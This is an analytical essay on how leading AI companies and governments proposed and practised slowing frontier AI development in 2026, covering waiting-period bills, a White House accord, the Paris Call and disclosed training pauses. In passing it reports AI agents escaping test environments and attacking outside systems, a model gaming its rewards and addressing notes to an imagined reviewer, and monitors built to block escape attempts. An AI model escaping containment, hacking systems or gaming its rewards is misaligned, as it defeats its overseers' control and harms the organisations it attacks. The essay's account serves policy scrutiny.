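The waiting period would apply to models with "significantly" higher capabilities, and a bill would have to define "significantly". If it meant five points on the Epoch index, a developer could make four successive models, each four points better than the one before, and never have to wait. The fourth would be 16 points better than the original, which is more than a year's progress at the old rate. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the best one that had already completed a waiting period.

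The safety thresholds in Amodei's plan resemble the limits that Pachocki, Altman and Brockman want, so the companies agree more about the form of a limit than about who should impose it. Amodei wants an agency to set the thresholds and have the power to block a model that crosses one without matching safeguards. OpenAI's perplexity proposal doesn't specify who would verify that a company had reached the required milestone, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

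An earlier draft bill from Anthropic was much weaker. Tech Trenches described a 37-page text, leaked in October, under which only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only by showing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The July break-out did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so a similar incident probably would not have qualified. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. Anthropic may have asked for less because it thought Congress would pass no more, it may have since changed its mind, or it may have preferred the weaker version. The text it supports in the next Congress will be better evidence of what it wants than either document.

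Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Their bill would avoid arguments about how long to wait, but an agency would still have to measure whether a model was too powerful for people to control, preferably before it was finished.

### The White House accord

The accord that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September has four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

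Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the ceremony but did not sign.

Zuckerberg and Huang could sign the accord because it matches their view of responsibility. It starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Zuckerberg had written two weeks earlier. Basu quotes Huang saying at the White House, "Safety is how trust is earned." The accord would not require Meta to wait for a rival or Nvidia's customers to train fewer models.

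The signatures show that the executives agree on audits, at least in principle. They disagree about whether anyone outside a company should be able to hold back a model that the company considers safe. Amodei thinks a developer could pass every check and still advance too fast for society or safety research to keep up. Zuckerberg thinks a company that has done the checks properly has no further reason to wait.

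However, executives can easily make a voluntary promise beside the president, so it is weak evidence that they agree. It is much easier for a company to choose an auditor than to accept one that its rivals trust and that it can't dismiss. The accord acknowledges that its measures might one day become law, and an executive's reaction to a bill making them compulsory would be better evidence of agreement than the signature was.

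### The Paris Call and a joint standards body

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

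The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call. The promised warnings would therefore not cover Google or Meta, whose models have both broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Unlike the White House accord, the call reaches beyond America, but it can't restrain the race between the two leading AI powers when neither has signed.

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have explored could be more useful for pacing, even though it would start with only three companies. It could keep the secret texts used to compare perplexity, choose benchmarks and replace them when they stopped being useful, and decide which evaluators were qualified. Much of this resembles ordinary technical standard-setting and carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a limit. Altman has suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord, whose regular meetings would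 also include Meta and xAI.

The companies would still have to let the government set the limit or risk another lawsuit. They have also made the least progress on this part. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry had discussed, which The Information covered under the headline "How Smart Is Too Smart?" The plan Pachocki published the following month did not include a first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

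## What the companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders asked the industry to slow down, held back some training or releases in 2026. Meta, whose leader rejected the request, did too. All three also launched new models or agents between September and November. The table lists the main delays they have disclosed.

| Company | What it held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | About four months |
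| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | From April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | After the July break-out | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Around August | Several weeks |
| Meta | Release of Muse | Before September | Several months |
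| OpenAI | Release of a model after GPT-6 Astra | Reported 29 September | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

The delays to Mythos, Muse and OpenAI's later model were to their release. Delays to training, which bear more directly on the self-improvement Amodei fears, were mostly shorter.

### OpenAI's pauses and its 2028 goal

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow work on Astra, later sold as GPT-6 Astra. Early tests suggested that the model might be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from 2023, required stronger safeguards at that level of capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing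 one of its own models over cyber risks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety. He wanted the whole industry to agree on safety standards, but OpenAI paused this training on its own.

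The hold on the large run ended ten days later. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it had restarted "the large frontier RL run" on 28 August under new security requirements and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about 11 weeks after the restart.

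OpenAI seems to have spent the time on safety. It isolated its research systems more thoroughly from the internet and extended its monitoring. It also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July break-out, and placed tempting targets nearby. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, though OpenAI designed and graded the test itself, and models are getting better at recognising tests.

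The pause was also narrow, as other research and product work continued (Fortune, 2026). The new monitoring may slow OpenAI more in the long run, because it uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI could do about a sixth less of that work, equivalent to losing two months of it every year. The overhead varies between kinds of work, and better methods may reduce it. But a continuing overhead like this is stronger evidence of changed priorities than a two-week pause that the company could make up for later.

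These events support Zuckerberg's view that a company can find a problem and slow down by itself, but they also show how much discretion the company keeps. On 1 September, 25 days after promising to slow down, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and concluded in the same post that its safeguards were good enough for release. The decision may have been right, but no outsider had the power to block it.

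OpenAI held back another model later that month, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the company had to balance keeping a model within the scope of its task with making sure it is not negligent in its work, even when it meets obstacles. If that model was GPT-6.2 Astra, customers waited about seven more weeks for it.

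OpenAI has kept its goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Altman announced in October 2025. The Indian Express reported that the company recently described itself as "making strong progress" towards a system that could advance both deep learning and alignment. The goal doesn't directly contradict Altman's call for a slowdown, since such a system could also speed up safety work and OpenAI could keep people in charge of it. But a developer that is prepared to wait until it can monitor its models properly cannot know which month it will finish. If OpenAI means what it has written about limits, it should make the goal conditional on meeting them and be willing to announce a delay.

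### Anthropic's delays and releases

Anthropic had slowed parts of its work before anyone there called publicly for a slowdown. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes several such slowdowns. In February the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to game its rewards. One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code when nobody had mentioned a reviewer.

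By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, which could teach a model to hide its reasoning. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

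After the summer's incidents, Anthropic paused training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a monitor that could block a model's attempt to escape. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Among leading developers, Anthropic was the second to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

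Anthropic also ran an experiment that suggests the April freeze was worthwhile. It trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had in July. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. So time spent repairing environments can make a model safer, and Anthropic can do this without an agreement with its rivals. But the repairs were incomplete, partly because human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms.

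These steps did not noticeably slow Anthropic's launches. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The last of the three unreleased models in METR's study finished training in September or October, so training continued after the summer pause and probably after the essay was published.

Amodei had asked for a slowdown that everyone would join, so he broke no promise by releasing models while his rivals did. But a reader of the September essay might have expected him to wait more than a month before releasing a faster model. The pretraining delay, which he described on 30 November, was the first step that clearly held back future capabilities.

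Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" in a race between companies only a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that Anthropic has also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic itself will decide when its detectors are good enough to end the hold.

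### Other explanations for a delay

Within hours of the announcement, readers on the forum LessWrong were debating whether the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the later stages of training. METR's dates make this plausible, since a company that completed a model in September or October might have plenty of work left on it before starting another. Kaplan's figures show how much a model can improve after pretraining.

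A shortage of computing power could also have made the delay convenient for Anthropic. The company had just spent $5 billion on extra capacity at short notice, and postponing a large pretraining run in November would have freed some chips for paying customers during a busy quarter.

A company can also have both safety and commercial reasons for a delay. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus attributed a delay of "more than a month" to protecting the model's weights from theft. Amodei's essay gives better alignment as another main reason. Guarding the weights protects the public from whoever might steal them, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property. Even a company with no interest in safety might therefore have waited.

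None of this shows that the delay was fake. Another reader replied that a chief executive who used such a public statement as cover for racing would risk exposure by a whistleblower, and investors could sue over a false prospectus. Anthropic most likely did delay the run, for several reasons, but nobody outside the company can tell how much later it will start than it would have anyway.

The same doubt applies to OpenAI and Meta. A delay is more convincing when the company wrote down the condition for it beforehand, as OpenAI did for Astra, or gives up something it can't easily recover. According to a comment under StanislavKrym's post, Amodei's essay also announces that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If they are still there in a year, that will be better evidence than the six-week delay, because Anthropic can catch up on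 a postponed run but can't recover the capabilities research they would have done in the meantime. An evaluator inside the company could count how many researchers have stayed in their new roles.

### How much access the evaluators received

Amodei promised in September to admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies. About a month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had begun work. Reuters reported that week that, during negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. CNA cited a person familiar with the talks who said Anthropic had recently become more open.

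Six METR researchers got most of the access Amodei had described. Anthropic also encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The main exception is that the researchers are not allowed to see model architecture.

The new terms are better than those for METR's study of research speed, which Sam McCandlish described as separate from the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could remove anything non-public from that study, but under the new terms it can remove only narrow categories of information. The first report under these terms will show how narrow the categories are in practice. A company could remove much of the evidence about faster research by describing it as architecture.

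Other evaluators have received much less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially, yet it is paying Accenture $200 million a year. That is a small part of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, but it might matter a great deal to the team doing the work.

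Mowshowitz called the promise excellent but wrote in thezvi that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because full access threatened their intellectual property. This seems slightly harsh about METR's work at Anthropic, since Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings, which few companies would do. The criticism fits OpenAI better, because in mid-October UA.News still described OpenAI's version as something the company had promised to introduce.

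### Meta, Google and xAI

Meta's delay of Muse was longer than the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it fits Zuckerberg's belief that each company should take the time it needs. But he himself announced how long the delay was, and outsiders have no earlier schedule to check it against. A company entering the market late might also take several extra months just to make its product work.

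His other commitment, to use the "significant majority" of Meta's computing power to serve people, would matter more for recursive self-improvement, but it is almost impossible for outsiders to check. He gives no figure in the statements quoted here. Whether Meta meets the commitment also depends on what counts as serving people. Meta uses its data centres to choose the posts and advertisements that billions of people see. If that counts, Meta could meet the commitment while devoting nearly all of its remaining capacity to self-improvement.

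OpenAI reportedly failed to keep a similar promise. In July 2023 it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and people familiar with the work told reporters that the team had never received anything like that share. Meta could make its own promise testable by publishing a percentage, defining each category and letting an outside auditor see the records of which jobs ran on which chips. The White House accord that Zuckerberg signed provides for auditors, but its measures concern monitoring and safety controls, so an auditor would not have to examine how Meta divides its computing power.

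Google has released models rapidly since Hassabis endorsed the direction of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases are weak evidence of whether Google has slowed development, because the models belong to one family and a company can release models quickly while holding back a training run. Google's Logan Kilpatrick made a more telling statement in September, when he said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wants to restrain.

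The brief endorsements from Musk and Hassabis committed xAI and Google to equally little. Both companies have signed the White House accord, and their choice of outside evaluators will be better evidence of their intentions than the endorsements were.

### Promises to slow down alone

Anthropic has changed its position on acting alone several times. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe, regardless of what competitors did.

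In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. It now committed to delaying development only if it considered itself the leader and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Kaplan said at the time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards that same month, so the danger had not receded, but changes in the competition had made the promise harder to keep.

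In June Anthropic went further and argued against pausing alone. According to Quartz (2026), it wrote that a pause by one laboratory would change who led the field without giving the world a chance to deliberate. It said a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries, each able to check on the others. It warned that training runs were much easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous". Five months later it postponed a pretraining run without any such agreement.

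These positions are compatible if Anthropic objects to a long unilateral pause but will accept a short one that leaves its lead mostly intact. The February condition is harder to reconcile with the company's recent conduct. Fable 5.2 set a record in November, and Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent. Both parts of the condition therefore appear to be met, and if Anthropic still applies it, the policy calls for a delay. The six weeks might be that delay. McCandlish promised in November to publish an account of where Anthropic stands against the policy, which should make clear whether they are.

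Amodei's position changed more sharply. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, he argued, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought denying those countries advanced chips could give democracies room to slow down, but only slightly. His September plan developed this idea, but by then he wanted an extra year or two.

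Between the essays, Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, its research sped up, and its revenue grew enormously. Either the new evidence or the new market position could have changed his mind. The dates cannot show which, so his reasoning is more useful. The evidence about misbehaving agents explains why he came to think delay more valuable, but it does not answer his January objection that authoritarian countries would continue. To answer that, he relies on the American lead and on chip controls, which he already favoured in January. He may have concluded that the lead was large enough to allow a delay, or that the danger had become great enough to justify giving up some of it.

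OpenAI changed its emphasis more quickly, and the evidence clearly came before the change. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI wrote in early June that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules for AI. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused training unilaterally, and by September Altman thought companies could start to coordinate without new laws. The attack was both new information about the danger and a threat to OpenAI's reputation, so the company would have had reason to act whether it was concerned about safety or its reputation.

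OpenAI and Anthropic had made their written safety commitments depend on their competitors' behavior before their leaders asked those competitors to slow down together. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic revised its own commitments in February 2026 for similar reasons. These changes support Amodei's claim that competition weakens safety promises, and they are also a reason not to rely on the promises the two companies are making now.

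Musk was among the backers of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, as Dawn (2026) recalled, but he had registered his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter appeared. He announced the company that July. The pause would have applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. xAI had no model until November, so the pause would have held back OpenAI and left Musk free to catch up. He may still have been sincere, since he had warned about AI for years before then.

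In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help that project instead. The charter suggested that the trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI now hopes to have an automated researcher within 16 months, and its main rival, Anthropic, was founded by people who left OpenAI over safety. In October, Altman spoke against leaving the technology to a single San Francisco laboratory, which suggests that he does not intend to stand aside for Anthropic.
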